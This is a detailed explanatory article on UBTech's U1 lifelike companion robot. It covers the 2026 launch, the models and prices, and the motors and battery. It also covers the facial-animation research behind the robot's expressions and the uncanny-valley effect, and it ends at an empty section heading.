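# UBTech's U1 companion robot

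## The launch, the company and the three models

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin, hair and moving eyes. UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, sells it as a companion under a new consumer brand, UWORLD. The robot talks with its user, makes eye contact and changes its expression, but it does not cook, clean or climb stairs. UBTech launched it on 30 June 2026 in three versions. The U1 Lite is a head and torso, the U1 Pro is a full body that cannot walk, and the U1 Ultra is a full body that walks. Prices in China run from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan, and only adults may buy one, as Chang reported in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (2026).

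### UBTech before the U1

Zhou Jian, who appears as James Zhou in the company's English releases, founded UBTech in March 2012 and still runs it. He traces the company to a broken Japanese robot. *人形机器人踩上“百万级”门槛* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, retells Zhou's story that he took the machine apart, found that a monopoly controlled the supply of its servos, and decided to make his own. A servo is a small motor that moves to a commanded position and holds it. A sensor measures the shaft's angle, a controller compares it with the commanded angle, and the motor corrects the difference. A humanoid robot needs dozens of servos. To pay for the work, Zhou sold his cars and then his flats. UBTech listed in Hong Kong in December 2023, becoming the first humanoid robot maker to list on any stock exchange.

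UBTech's main business today is the Walker S, a line of humanoids that carry bins, sort parts and inspect products in factories. Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) gave sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025; Bamboo Works' *Full Truck Alliance does infrastructure*, a business news digest, put the 2024 figure at three. "Full-size" here means taller than 160 centimetres, and excludes toys and remote-controlled robots. UBTech ranks itself first in the world in that class by units and by revenue. For humanoids of all sizes, DoNews' *99 万元赛博伴侣，优必选开启人形机器人“大哥大”时刻？*, a column from July 2026, gave UBTech about 7 per cent of the roughly 13,000 shipped in 2025, behind its Chinese rivals AgiBot with 39 per cent and Unitree with 32. Sales of 1,079 units would be nearer 8 per cent.

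UBTech is growing but still loses money. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* shows a loss of 789.8 million yuan on revenue of 2,001.0 million, up 53.3 per cent from the year before. Full-size humanoids brought in 820.6 million yuan of that revenue. In the first half of 2026, the company sold 921 full-size humanoids and lost 338.8 million yuan on revenue of 1,269.1 million, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Both losses were smaller than those of a year earlier. UBTech has covered them by selling shares. Three placements in 2025 raised about HK$5.88 billion, according to Bamboo Works, and the company ended that year with 4.92 billion yuan in cash. That would cover about six years of losses at the 2025 rate, so UBTech did not need the U1 to survive.

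### Why UBTech turned to homes

At the launch, Zhou presented a three-stage plan. Robots first take over dangerous and repetitive work, which is the Walker S's job. They then enter daily life as companions and service workers, which is the U1's stage. For the last stage, UBTECH (2026) promised "increasingly seamless interaction between humans and intelligent robots" in its English launch release. In Chinese, Zhou described this stage as a deep fusion of people and machines without boundaries, according to *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (刁, 2026) in China Science Daily. In the same article, Zhou speculated that people may one day live on a basic guarantee, creative earnings and dividends from robots. The company's timeline sets 2023 to 2033 as the period for making humanoids part of everyday life.

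He argued for companionship in particular because it is scarce. Humanity has got past the struggle for food and warmth, he said, but many people still want someone to notice them, keep them company and make them feel safe. 南方+'s *超仿生人形机器人来了，售价11.98万起* (2026) listed his examples: a robot could take the form of a lost relative or of parents who live far away, or act as a therapist, carer or conversation partner. Tan Min (Michael Tam in English), the head of UWORLD, cited projections that China's market for such robots will grow from tens of billions of yuan in 2026 to on the order of a trillion in 2036. UBTech did not name the forecaster in its release.

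Another, plainer reason is that a companion that mostly sits and talks can go on sale long before an all-round household robot. Conversation requires far less of a robot's hands and legs than housework does, and these are where humanoids remain weak. In January 2026 UBTech said its newest factory model, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker. *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports this figure and the company's target of 80 per cent by 2027. UBTech also conceded that an all-round household robot is at least five to ten years away, as 文 (2026) reported in *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人*.

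Wang Wentao, a researcher at Chongqing University of Technology, attributed the move to investors who want a consumer story that lifts valuations, according to *“机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板”* (杨 and 王, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. He added that a home robot must be able to read emotions, perceive its surroundings and stop in an emergency, and that humanoids still have many shortcomings in these areas. His claim about investors' motives is hard to test, but it is consistent with UBTech's description of UWORLD as its expected "second growth engine".

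### From presale to launch

The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- **20 May:** Zhou introduces the UWORLD brand.
- **2 June:** The presale opens on the shopping site JD.com, before UBTech has announced a price. Buyers pay a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan.
- **30 June:** UBTech launches the U1 in Shenzhen and announces the prices.
- **15 July:** The presale is due to close. On the same day China's Interim Measures on AI services that imitate human interaction take effect.
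- **16 September:** Planned start of deliveries.

The delivery date had shifted by the launch. In early June, Zhang (2026) gave 15 September as the latest delivery date in *UWORLD announces pre-sale of the world's first full-size bionic consumer humanoid robots*. On 30 June, 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* said deliveries would begin on 16 September. 杨 (2026) reported in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？* that UBTech said on 28 September that deliveries had begun, while customer service at its JD.com shop told the newspaper that they had not.

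UBTech held the U1 launch event on the afternoon of Tuesday 30 June. Articles often date the launch to July, probably because UBTech sent out the press release the next morning under a Shenzhen dateline of 1 July. UBTECH (2026) put the same text on the American newswire at 10.27 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June, which was 10.27 a.m. on 1 July in Shenzhen.

The event lasted about three hours. *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (杜, 2026) reports that UBTech showed more than 20 robots, and likens the hall to auditions for a pop group. One robot danced to *La La Land* with a human partner, another reminded a grandfather to take his medicine, and a group walked a catwalk. The company announced 13,361 orders, set up an ethics committee and promised to donate 100 customised robots during the year.

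杨 and 王, reporters who tried the robots, found the gait obviously mechanical, some of the faces unnatural and the replies slightly late. They also found that the robots did not match the computer-rendered pictures UBTech had published beforehand. Some people online complained that the robots were not as advertised. The reporter from 南方+ had a better impression, describing springy skin, moving eyes and a close human likeness. Some visitors thought the robots looked human enough to cause the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease that many people feel at a figure that is almost human.

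### Terms in the specifications

UBTech advertises 88 degrees of freedom for the U1 series, while the Lite has 24 active ones. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a part can move. A neck that turns left and right has one, and a neck that also nods has two. A motor drives an active degree of freedom, while a passive one allows movement only when someone or something else moves the part, as with the arm of a shop mannequin.

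The robot's conversation comes from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to follow others, and can therefore compose a reply. Such a program can run on a chip inside the robot (on-device processing) or on remote servers (cloud processing). On-device processing can work without an internet connection and keeps what the user says at home, but the chip limits the size of the model. Remote servers can run much larger models, but the robot must send data out of the house to use them. Chang reported that the U1's emotional model runs locally, on a processor from the Chinese firm Rockchip. UBTech describes the design to its shareholders as "edge-cloud collaborative intelligence", which means a mixture of on-device and cloud processing.

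### Models and prices

| Version | Price in China (yuan) | Price abroad (US$) | Body | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | 119,800 | 27,500 | Head and torso, under 14 kg, 24 active degrees of freedom | Talks, moves its face and neck |
| U1 Pro | 169,800 | 35,000 | Full body; male 183 cm and 42 kg, female 168 cm and 35.2 kg | Talks, with finer face and neck movement; cannot walk or do housework |
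| U1 Ultra | 880,000 (female), 990,000 (male) | Up to 179,995 (male) | Full body, more than 60 active degrees of freedom | Talks, walks and dances |

The Pro is the model UBTech had advertised and put on presale in June. It comes in a male version named Nix and a female one named Una. Hours after the launch, JD.com offered a coupon that cut the Pro's price to 159,800 yuan. The Ultra is aimed mainly at businesses such as care providers and high-end reception desks, and has far more computing power, at 2,070 trillion operations per second. All three models run for only two to four hours on a charge (杨, 2026, *售价百万的机器人伴侣续航只有四个小时*).

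The female Ultra costs 710,200 yuan more than the Pro, mostly for a body that moves by itself. For comparison, the full-size humanoids in UBTech's factory business brought in about 760,000 yuan each in 2025, including services. The Ultra sells for more than that, and the Pro for less than a quarter of it. According to 李, the male Ultra costs more than the female because it is larger and has more parts.

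News reports outside China often give the price of the U1 as "about 15,000 euros". This is the Chinese price of the Lite, 119,800 yuan, converted to euros. The Lite is only a head and torso. The full-body version in the publicity pictures, which cannot walk, costs about 21,000 euros at the same exchange rate. eWeek's *China's UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (2026) lists the Lite at US$27,500 for international buyers, over 50% more than the Chinese price, which converts to US$17,650.

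### What "world's first" and "mass-produced" rest on

UBTech's release calls the U1 the "World's First Full-Size Mass-Produced Ultra-Bionic Humanoid Robot". "Ultra-bionic" is the company's term for a robot that closely imitates a human body. Without the other adjectives, the claim would be false, because similar robots already existed. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built Geminoid, a silicone-skinned double of himself, in 2006; Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong presented Sophia in 2016; and the American firm Realbotix showed Aria, a full-size companion with a silicone face, in January 2025. Companion robots had also been mass-produced before. Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in 1999, and SoftBank had about 27,000 Pepper robots made, each a 120-centimetre humanoid on wheels with a plastic shell. The Lite hardly counts as full-size under UBTech's own 160-centimetre rule.

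The body of the release softens "mass-produced" to "designed for mass production", and no customer had received a U1 by the day of the launch. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026), an AFP story, attributed the claim to the company, while 杜's report in the Shenzhen press stated as fact that no other maker can produce such robots at scale. The support for the claim is a plan for a factory. Zhou contrasted UBTech with workshops that can make only a few hundred lifelike robots, and told 南方+ that his own lines could turn out more than 10,000, and perhaps 50,000 in 2027. As an example, he said that workers have until now implanted eyebrows and eyelashes by hand, and that UBTech aims to have a machine do it on the production line. The company has some relevant experience, having built about a thousand Walker S2 robots in 2025 and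 ended that year with capacity for over 6,000 full-size humanoids annually. But a Walker has no skin, eyelashes or human face, and UBTech still had to work out a factory process for those parts.

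## What the body can and cannot do

Most of the 88 degrees of freedom that UBTech advertises for the U1 have no motor. According to one report from the launch, 24 are active and 64 are passive, so the elbows and knees bend only when an owner poses them.

### Where the motors are

Most of the U1's 24 active degrees of freedom are in the head. Jiao Jichao, the UBTech vice-president who runs its humanoid research institute, said the head has 19 servos, according to 罗 (2026), in *订单突破1.3万台！“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*. These servos move the face. That leaves five degrees of freedom for the neck, arms, hands, waist and legs together. A neck that turns, nods and tilts needs at least three, which leaves at most two for the rest of the body.

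Two motors are not enough to make a humanoid walk. The G1, a 130-centimetre robot from Unitree (2025), has twelve in its legs: three at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle.

For walking, where a robot's motors are matters more than how many it has. Tien Kung, a research humanoid that UBTech launched with a Beijing robotics centre in 2025, has at most 20 degrees of freedom, yet it moves stably at 10 kilometres an hour, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH’s full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025). UBTech's newest factory robot, the Walker S3, has 51 degrees of freedom, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). The U1 is advertised as having 88.

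The split into 24 active and 64 passive degrees of freedom most likely describes the U1 Pro. UBTech's launch release gives the total of 88 for the whole series, but the Lite has no arms or legs to hold 64 passive joints. The total also predates the Ultra. eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Opens Preorders for Lifelike Humanoid Robot Companions* reported it in June, when only the Pro was on presale. The Lite also has 24 active degrees of freedom, so the limbs on the Pro, which costs 50,000 yuan more, probably contain no motors. The Pro may have slightly more than 24, because UBTech promises finer movement of its face and neck.

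The Ultra needs many more, over 60 according to UBTech. If its head also uses 19, more than 40 remain for the neck, trunk, arms, hands and legs. The G1 has 43 in its most elaborate version.

| Robot | Height | Degrees of freedom | Stated hours per charge | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Pro | 168 or 183 cm | 88, of which about 24 active | 2 to 4 | No |
| U1 Ultra | 168 or 183 cm | More than 60 active | 2 to 4 | Yes |
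| Walker S3 | 174 cm | 51 | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Unitree G1 | 130 cm | 23 to 43 | About 2 | Yes |
| Tien Kung | 170 cm | Up to 20 | 3 working, 6 standing | Yes |

UBTech's release gives the total of 88 without the split, and several journalists took it for a count of motors. Chang wrote of "88 servo joints", nearly four times as many motors as the Pro seems to have. 零度 (2026), in *优必选周剑：超仿生机器人订单破万*, wrote that the robot's 88 movable joints let it raise a hand, sit down and turn round. eWeek concluded that the robots were "built for mobility", although the model then on presale cannot walk.

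UBTech also claims that the U1 can "replicate up to 90% of fundamental human movements", but its release does not define a fundamental movement or list any. The claim could be roughly true of the Pro if it refers to poses, since someone can arrange the robot's body to sit, reach or wave, as they could with any jointed figure. It is false for the Pro if it refers to movements the robot makes by itself, because the Pro has no motors below the neck and cannot walk, stand up, reach or grip unaided. The Ultra does have motors there, and 李 wrote that it can run and jump. At the launch it walked and danced, which is too little to support a figure of 90 per cent.

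### The neck

Below the face, the neck is the only part of the Pro that clearly moves by itself. UBTech calls it a "dual-pivot biomimetic cervical spine", meaning that it bends in two places. People similarly nod mostly at the top of the neck, where the skull meets the spine, and lean the head forward from lower down. A single hinge could only tip the robot's head, but two pivots let it lean the neck forward at the bottom and tilt the head back at the top, so that the face moves towards the listener and stays level.

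The neck moves through a four-bar linkage, a loop of four rigid bars with a pivot at each corner. When a motor turns one bar, the other moving bars follow fixed paths. Such a linkage lets designers place the motor away from the part it moves, which helps in a neck, where there is little room. The mechanism also locks itself if the power fails. The motor can turn the joint, but the weight of the head cannot turn the motor backwards, so the head stays in place when the battery runs out instead of dropping onto the chest.

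The U1 turns its neck to keep facing the person it is talking to. Robots usually do this by finding a face in the camera image and turning the head to centre it, repeating the correction many times a second. The U1's two cameras also make it possible to estimate distance, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. 罗 noted that such a robot must turn with very little lag, and found the display robots' head movements smooth. The neck's range is limited, so someone who walks behind a seated Pro will probably go out of its sight.

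### What moved at the launch

Most of the robots on display stood still or moved only their upper bodies, according to 零度. He said buyers would have to wait for deliveries to judge the walking, long-term reliability and battery life at home. Of the three models, only the Ultra has the motors for the dance and the catwalk. 杨 and 王 found the gait mechanical and could not tell how capable the hands were.

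UBTech did little to help the audience tell the models apart. 杨 and 王 asked whether the robots on the catwalk were Ultras or the much cheaper Pros, and got no useful answer. A DoNews column describes a "U1 Pro" that raised its right hand and waved, with fingers that bent almost like a person's. But the column gives the robot's height as 175 centimetres, which fits neither version of the Pro, so the writer may well have been watching an Ultra.

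Customer service staff at UWORLD's JD.com shop told 杨 and 王 that the Pro on presale can neither walk by itself nor do housework, and that the company would announce any later upgrade to the robot's movement. New software could make the existing motors move better, but it cannot move a joint that has no motor, so a Pro that walks would need a different body.

The release nevertheless lists "premium domestic service applications" among the uses of the U1 series. *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (丁, 2026) reports that an insider told a Beijing newspaper that "domestic service" here means keeping a family company. The wording could confuse customers, and one asked in the comments under the JD.com listing whether the robot could do chores.

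Because the Pro cannot walk and lacks working hands, it also has closer competitors than UBTech's factory robots do. Liang Zhenpeng, an industry analyst, told 杨 and 王 that these gaps leave little to distinguish it except a known brand and a lifelike shape. The two reporters noted that other Chinese firms, such as EX Robots, already make lifelike robots that do not walk.

The Ultra can walk, so it could fall on someone or bump into them, a risk the Pro largely avoids. Wang Wentao, the Chongqing researcher, said that humanoid technology from factories lacks millimetre-wave radar for sensing its surroundings and that its emergency stop has not been certified by UL, an American product-safety organisation. He was speaking about the technology in general. UBTech intends the Ultra mainly for businesses, where staff can supervise it.

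### Size, weight and care

The U1 is very light for its height. The male version is 183 centimetres tall and weighs 42 kilograms, and the female version is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 35.2 kilograms. The healthy weight range for a man of 183 centimetres starts at 62 kilograms. The Pro cannot walk to another room, so its low weight helps whoever has to move it. But 42 kilograms is still a heavy load for one person, and Zhou named older people among the intended users at home.

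丁 lists these heights and weights as the Ultra's, together with an 8,100 mAh battery and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. 刁 gives the same heights and weights for the male and female versions without naming a model. These measurements more probably belong to the Pro. RFID世界网's *神似“芭比娃娃”，优世界“伴侣”仿生人形机器人预订单6天超2110台* (2026) listed them on 9 June for the robot then on presale, three weeks before UBTech announced the Ultra. The Ultra can walk and has some 40 more motors than the Pro, so it should weigh more. The Walker S3 weighs 59.3 kilograms although it is nine centimetres shorter than the male U1. The computer does not match the Ultra either, because the most powerful Jetson Orin performs 275 trillion operations per second, while UBTech gives the Ultra 2,070 trillion.

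The battery also suggests that the U1 moves little. The energy in an 8,100 mAh battery depends on its voltage. At 48 volts, a common choice for robots, it would hold about 0.39 kilowatt-hours. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 uses 2.3 kilowatt-hours in about two hours of active work, an average of more than a kilowatt, according to RFID世界网's *优必选回应仿生机器人伦理与续航问题* (2026). At that rate, the U1 would run for about 20 minutes. Over four hours, the same battery could supply about 100 watts, which is plausible for a robot that sits, talks and moves its face. The Ultra's own weight and battery capacity remain uncertain.

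The U1 is not waterproof. Owners may wipe its silicone skin with a damp cloth, but they must not rinse, spray or soak it. The robot's working temperature is 0 to 40 °C, which rules out outdoor use on winter days in much of northern China.

### The dispute over battery life

In early July, a complaint spread across Chinese social media that a 990,000-yuan robot could not last a night. UBTech told 澎湃新闻 on 6 July that full-size humanoids across the industry basically all run for two to four hours (*跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议*, 2026). TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026) reported the reply in English.

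Market data from the summer support UBTech on battery life. *最高卖99万，续航仅4小时？* (严, 2026) cites the research firm TrendForce's finding that most mass-produced humanoids run for two to four hours, usually on less than two kilowatt-hours. Unitree's H1 lasts just under four hours when stationary.

But this comparison makes the Pro's battery life look better than it is. Most of the robots behind the industry figure use their energy to walk, balance and lift, and the Pro does none of these. Tien Kung runs for three hours when working and six when only standing. A seated robot with motors in its head and neck should run longer than a walking one unless its battery is small, as the Pro's appears to be.

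Critics also objected that a robot is harder to keep powered at home than in a factory. The robotics commentators at 机器风潮, whose article RFID世界网 carried, argued that factories put high-power charging stations beside the production line, but nobody would install such heavy equipment at home. An industry source told 严 that factories can swap batteries or use denser ones, whereas people at home have no special equipment and use a robot at unpredictable times. A robot that reminds an older person to take medicine, as one did on stage at the launch, has to be running when the dose is due.

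Much of this objection does not apply to the Pro. UBTech told 严 that it charges in at most 90 minutes when switched off, and that people can use it while it charges. If the estimate of 0.39 kilowatt-hours is right, charging takes less than 300 watts, which any wall socket can supply. Since the Pro cannot walk, the user can leave it plugged in all day with little loss. The battery then matters mainly when somebody wants to move the robot or forgets to plug it in.

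Short battery life is a bigger problem for the Ultra, because plugging it in would stop it from walking around, a feature its buyer has paid for. An eight-hour shift at a reception desk would use two to four full charges. Zhou wants robots to replace the phone as the main way people use AI, but even a plugged-in Pro falls well short of that, because a phone lasts most of a day and goes wherever its owner goes.

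Yan also cites a 2025 white paper in which the research firm EVTank predicted that household humanoids would need another three to five years to run reliably for more than eight hours. UBTech's factory robots have already come close. On 29 November, less than five months after its reply, the company unveiled the Walker S3, which it says runs for up to eight hours on a charge and lets users swap one battery while another powers the robot. Eight hours is twice the upper end of the range UBTech had called normal. The Walker S3 also has the same computing power as the Ultra, so by UBTech's figures a walking robot with that computing power can run for a full working day.

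## How the face and skin imitate a person

The U1's likeness to a person depends mostly on its face, because the Lite and the Pro move little else. Jiao Jichao of UBTech told 罗 that the head's 19 servos can form more than 30 "micro-expressions". In *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人*, 顾 (2026) reports that Tan Min gave a blink, a raised eyebrow and a slight lift at the corners of the mouth as examples. 顾 also says the face alone has 24 degrees of freedom, but that is more likely the number of active ones in the whole robot.

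### From a written sentence to a moving face

Jiao only outlined UBTech's method, but published research on similar heads shows the steps involved. *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) uses the Mandarin sentence *Bàba mǎi báicài* ("Dad buys cabbage") as a test because the lips have to close four times, for three b's and an m.

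The language model produces the sentence as text, and a speech program turns it into sound. Software then chooses a mouth shape for each sound. Many sounds look the same because they differ only inside the mouth and throat. For example, b, p and m all need closed lips. Li and colleagues could therefore cover Mandarin with 14 mouth shapes, or visemes, each a short recorded movement. The cabbage sentence needs four: closed lips for b and m, a wide-open mouth for a, a half-open one for ai, and bared teeth for c.

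Playing these shapes one after another would look jerky, because people prepare one sound while still making another. In the syllable *tu*, the lips are already rounding for the u when the t begins. Li and colleagues imitate this overlap, called coarticulation, by blending the consonant's shape V₁ into the vowel's shape V₂:

V(τ) = (1 − w)V₁ + wV₂, where w = ((1 − cos πτ)/2)^0.7

τ runs from 0 at the start of the syllable to 1 at its end, and w rises from 0 to 1 with it. A consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of a syllable, which is too short for the motors to close the lips. Under this formula, the consonant's shape still has about 81 per cent of the weight after a fifth of the syllable, so the motors have more time to close them.

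The rest of the face needs an expression that suits the words. The system described by Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *ROSE* uses the text to choose an expression, such as a smile or a sceptical look, and the audio around each moment to shape the lips. UBTech's emotional model also matches mouth shape and expression to meaning, according to 罗. A companion also spends much of its time listening, and its face would look switched off if it froze whenever the user spoke. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, therefore generate movements for listening as well as speaking.

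Finally, software converts the movements into motor commands. Li and colleagues describe the lips and jaw with 27 numbers but have only 14 motors to move them, so each motor's command is a weighted sum of several of those numbers. A smile and a sideways stretch of the mouth, for instance, use the same motor at each corner.

The U1 has fewer motors in its head than comparable research robots. Rena, the robot in *Awakening Facial Emotional Expressions in Human-Robot* (2025), has 12 for the mouth and 8 for the eyes and brows. The Columbia University robot head in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (2026), which Hu, Lin and colleagues built to study speech, has 26 facial motors, according to SciTechDaily.

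| Head | Motors | Of these, for the mouth and jaw |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | 19 | About 9 (estimate) |
| Rena | 20 | 12 |
| Hu and colleagues | 26 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 29 | 14 |

The estimate for the U1 assumes eight motors for the eyeballs and eyelids and two for the brows, as in the design by Zhang and colleagues. Nine well-placed motors can produce recognisable speech movements, but more of the face's movements then have to share a motor.

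### Why the software has to learn the skin

Engineers can calculate where a motor will move a steel lever, but Jiao said that the real movement differs greatly from the simulated one once elastic silicone covers the mechanism. As the silicone stretches, it resists the motor and drags the neighbouring skin along, so doubling a motor's movement does not double the smile. Lifting the lip can also change how far another motor moves the cheek.

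UBTech collected large amounts of data on how the servos move and how the silicone stretches in response, and used it to learn the link between them. Hu and colleagues describe one way to do this. Their robot made random faces in front of a camera, which recorded 20,000 images together with the motor commands that produced them. One neural network learned to compress each image into 16 numbers that capture the shape of the lips, and a second learned to turn such numbers into smooth motor commands. To make the robot speak, the software creates a video of how its face should look, compresses each frame and passes the numbers to the second network. The training penalised lips that failed to close on b, p and m, because viewers easily notice that mistake.

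Fu and colleagues recorded 129,431 images of their robot. They leave out the video when the robot speaks, which raised the face's movement rate from 15 to 60 frames a second.

Mass production adds another problem, because no two skins or mechanisms are quite identical. Li and colleagues corrected their single head by hand, which would be impractical for more than 10,000 heads. *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (2026) describes a routine that a factory could automate, in which each motor moves through its full range while a camera records how points on the face shift. Jiao said UBTech's data serve the same purpose, which is to make every robot's face behave alike.

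### Training on simulated people

UBTech also needs examples of which expression goes with which words. Jiao said that the company cannot gather these from users on a large scale without endangering their privacy. Instead, it generates many digital people on a simulation platform, collects their micro-expressions and pairs these with speech. The software can learn from this data which expression to make, but UBTech still needs recordings of real robot heads to teach it how to make that expression, because digital faces have no motors or silicone.

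The closest published parallel is a model that Fu and colleagues trained on 32,021 clips of humans, digital people and robots. The model separates a face's identity from its movement, and represents movement in the same way for all three. A smile learned from a digital person can therefore drive the robot. The model learned to follow written descriptions of expressions by training on captions for 1,760 clips of digital people. *SingingBot* (2026) also drives a robot from a digital face, but professional animators matched the two by adjusting 32 motors by hand.

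None of these research heads passes for a person. Viewers rated Fu and colleagues' robot 3.41 out of 5 for realism and 3.78 for lip movement. When the same robot ran the Columbia method, it scored 2.98 and 3.40. In the Columbia team's own survey, participants chose its method over two simpler ones 62.5 per cent of the time, and the team called its robots "still far from natural". Li and colleagues computed jaw movements that had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of human speakers, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the U1 looked fully natural, it would be well ahead of this research.

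### How much lag people notice

UBTech claims a lag of 20 milliseconds between the U1's voice and its lips. That is plausible for the commands sent to the motors, since one frame lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. The motors and skin then take time to move, so the lag a user sees would be longer than the lag in the commands.

People tolerate much longer lags than this. In *Synchrony perception of audiovisual speech is a reliable, yet individual construct* (Gijbels, Lalonde and colleagues, 2025), 17 adults watched clips of spoken words in which the picture ran up to half a second ahead of the sound. The most sensitive person still judged half the clips to be in sync when the picture led by 125 milliseconds, and the least sensitive did so at 378 milliseconds.

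Slow motors cause the opposite error: the sound arrives before the picture. People seem to tolerate this less, according to *Surmising synchrony of sound and sight*, so the U1 probably has a smaller margin for error than those figures suggest. Even so, 20 milliseconds is within the range of ordinary speech. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, measured simple syllables and found that the sound came from 20 milliseconds before the matching lip movement to 70 milliseconds after it. If UBTech's figure is accurate for the lips, users should not notice the lag.

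A steady lag is also easy to correct, because the robot produces its own voice and can delay the sound until the lips are in position. Human speakers begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound, as Hu and colleagues note, and a robot that already has the text can do the same. Mistakes in mouth shape are harder to fix, because changing the timing won't help if the lips stay open on the b of *báicài*.

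### Skin, warmth and the parts underneath

The U1's skin has three layers and imitates pores, blood vessels and fingerprints, according to 顾. UBTech says sensors in the body let the robot detect a user's heartbeat during a hug, and that the user can feel the robot's body warmth. The Pro can hug back only if the user positions its arms.

Keeping a body warm takes a lot of energy. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts of heat. The U1's battery could supply about that much power for four hours, if the earlier estimate of its capacity is right. The robot therefore probably warms only part of its body, or heats itself mainly while plugged in.

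Jiao said the head has 2,000 to 3,000 parts, 60 to 70 per cent as many as an entire Walker S2 factory robot. Much of the difficulty is fitting the motors into a human-sized head. Fu and colleagues fitted 34 motors, including those for the neck, into a head 19.5 centimetres long. They placed most of them at the top and back and ran cables through flexible sheaths to the face. Cables save space but can only pull. Hu and colleagues chose rigid links, which can also push the lips outwards, as needed for a pout or a "w" sound.

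### What visitors saw

罗 gave the most favourable account, in Science and Technology Daily. In UBTech's display area, 罗 found the blinking, head turns and micro-expressions natural and fluid, noticed no delay in conversation and thought the skin felt almost like a person's. 杨 and 王 thought some of the faces looked unnatural. 顾 watched a livestreamed demonstration in which two robots sat on a sofa and talked with an older person. The robots spoke fluently, but their faces were clearly stiff. One viewer commented that the robot looked like a person from a distance and like a machine up close.

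杨 and 王 criticised only some of the robots, so 罗 may have seen better ones. But the critical accounts of the face are more convincing, because two separate reports describe stiff faces, and even research heads with more motors have the same problem. Tan's claim that the U1 is more than 90 per cent lifelike cannot be checked without knowing what he was measuring. The praise for the skin is more convincing than the criticism, because the reporter from 南方+ also liked the feel of it, and 顾 had seen it only on a screen.

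It is hard to tell from watching whether the stiffness comes from the motors, the skin or the software that chooses the expressions. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System* (2026) describes a simple test of another robot, whose makers pulled each wire by hand, first without the silicone skin and then with it, to see which movements the skin suppressed.

Many of the complaints online were about appearance. People used the phrase 货不对板 ("the goods do not match the sample"), and some suggested that the robots needed a better make-up artist. 丁 quotes a trade publication as saying that the presale publicity had raised hopes so high that the real robots were a letdown. The faces in UBTech's advertising were computer-rendered, so they could take any shape without having to hide motors or stretch silicone.

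Other customers had wanted a particular face. UBTech had said before the launch that it was working with the owners of popular characters, and one fan told 杨 and 王 that she had hoped for a video game character. She had expected to pay about 150,000 yuan, close to the Pro's discounted price, but lost interest when UBTech announced nothing of the kind at the launch. Staff at the JD.com shop told 顾 that buyers can choose only the hairstyle, clothes and make-up, because of the robot's structure and the moulds for its face. Engineers normally have to redesign the mechanism under the face by hand for each new face shape, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose software designs the mechanism from a single portrait.

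### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human. Their liking then drops sharply into unease, and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. This drop is called the uncanny valley because it looks like a valley on a graph.

Experiments have had mixed results on how general the uncanny valley effect is. *Conceptualization and Validation of a Novel Protocol for Investigating the Uncanny Valley* (2018) found it for humanoid robots in two studies and reports that very human-like figures can unnerve people enough that they try to avoid the figures. But when Bartneck and colleagues compared Ishiguro's robot double with Ishiguro himself in 2009, people liked the robot no less than the man, and its movements did not make them like it less.

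One explanation for the mixed results is that mismatched features cause the unease more than human likeness itself does. *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026) cites one experiment in which a mismatch between how realistic a face and its voice were produced the effect, and another in which uneven realism strengthened it but doubt about whether the figure was human did not. This is a problem for the U1, since 顾 saw it speak fluently with a stiff face. A better voice could make the robot more unsettling unless the face also improves.

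Most of this evidence comes from first encounters, while a U1 owner will see the same face every day. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley and trust, describes an experiment in which people met a robot repeatedly, with three to ten days between sessions. The robot had a human-like face, a mechanical one or a blend of the two. People's discomfort fell with repeated contact, but the differences between the faces remained, and the blended face was still the most unsettling. Owners will probably get used to the U1's face to some extent, but may never feel as comfortable with it as with a more consistent face, including a plainly mechanical one.

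The U1 also relies on eye contact, which unease can disrupt. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) tracked people's gaze over three sessions with a robot and found that those who thought it uncanny tended to look away while chatting. Their gaze changed over time along with their opinion of the robot. The same measure could show whether U1 owners are getting used to theirs, but a few sessions cannot show how people react after months at home. Deliveries were due to start in mid-September, so by early December no customer had lived with a U1 for three months.

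## How the U1 reads emotions and holds a conversation

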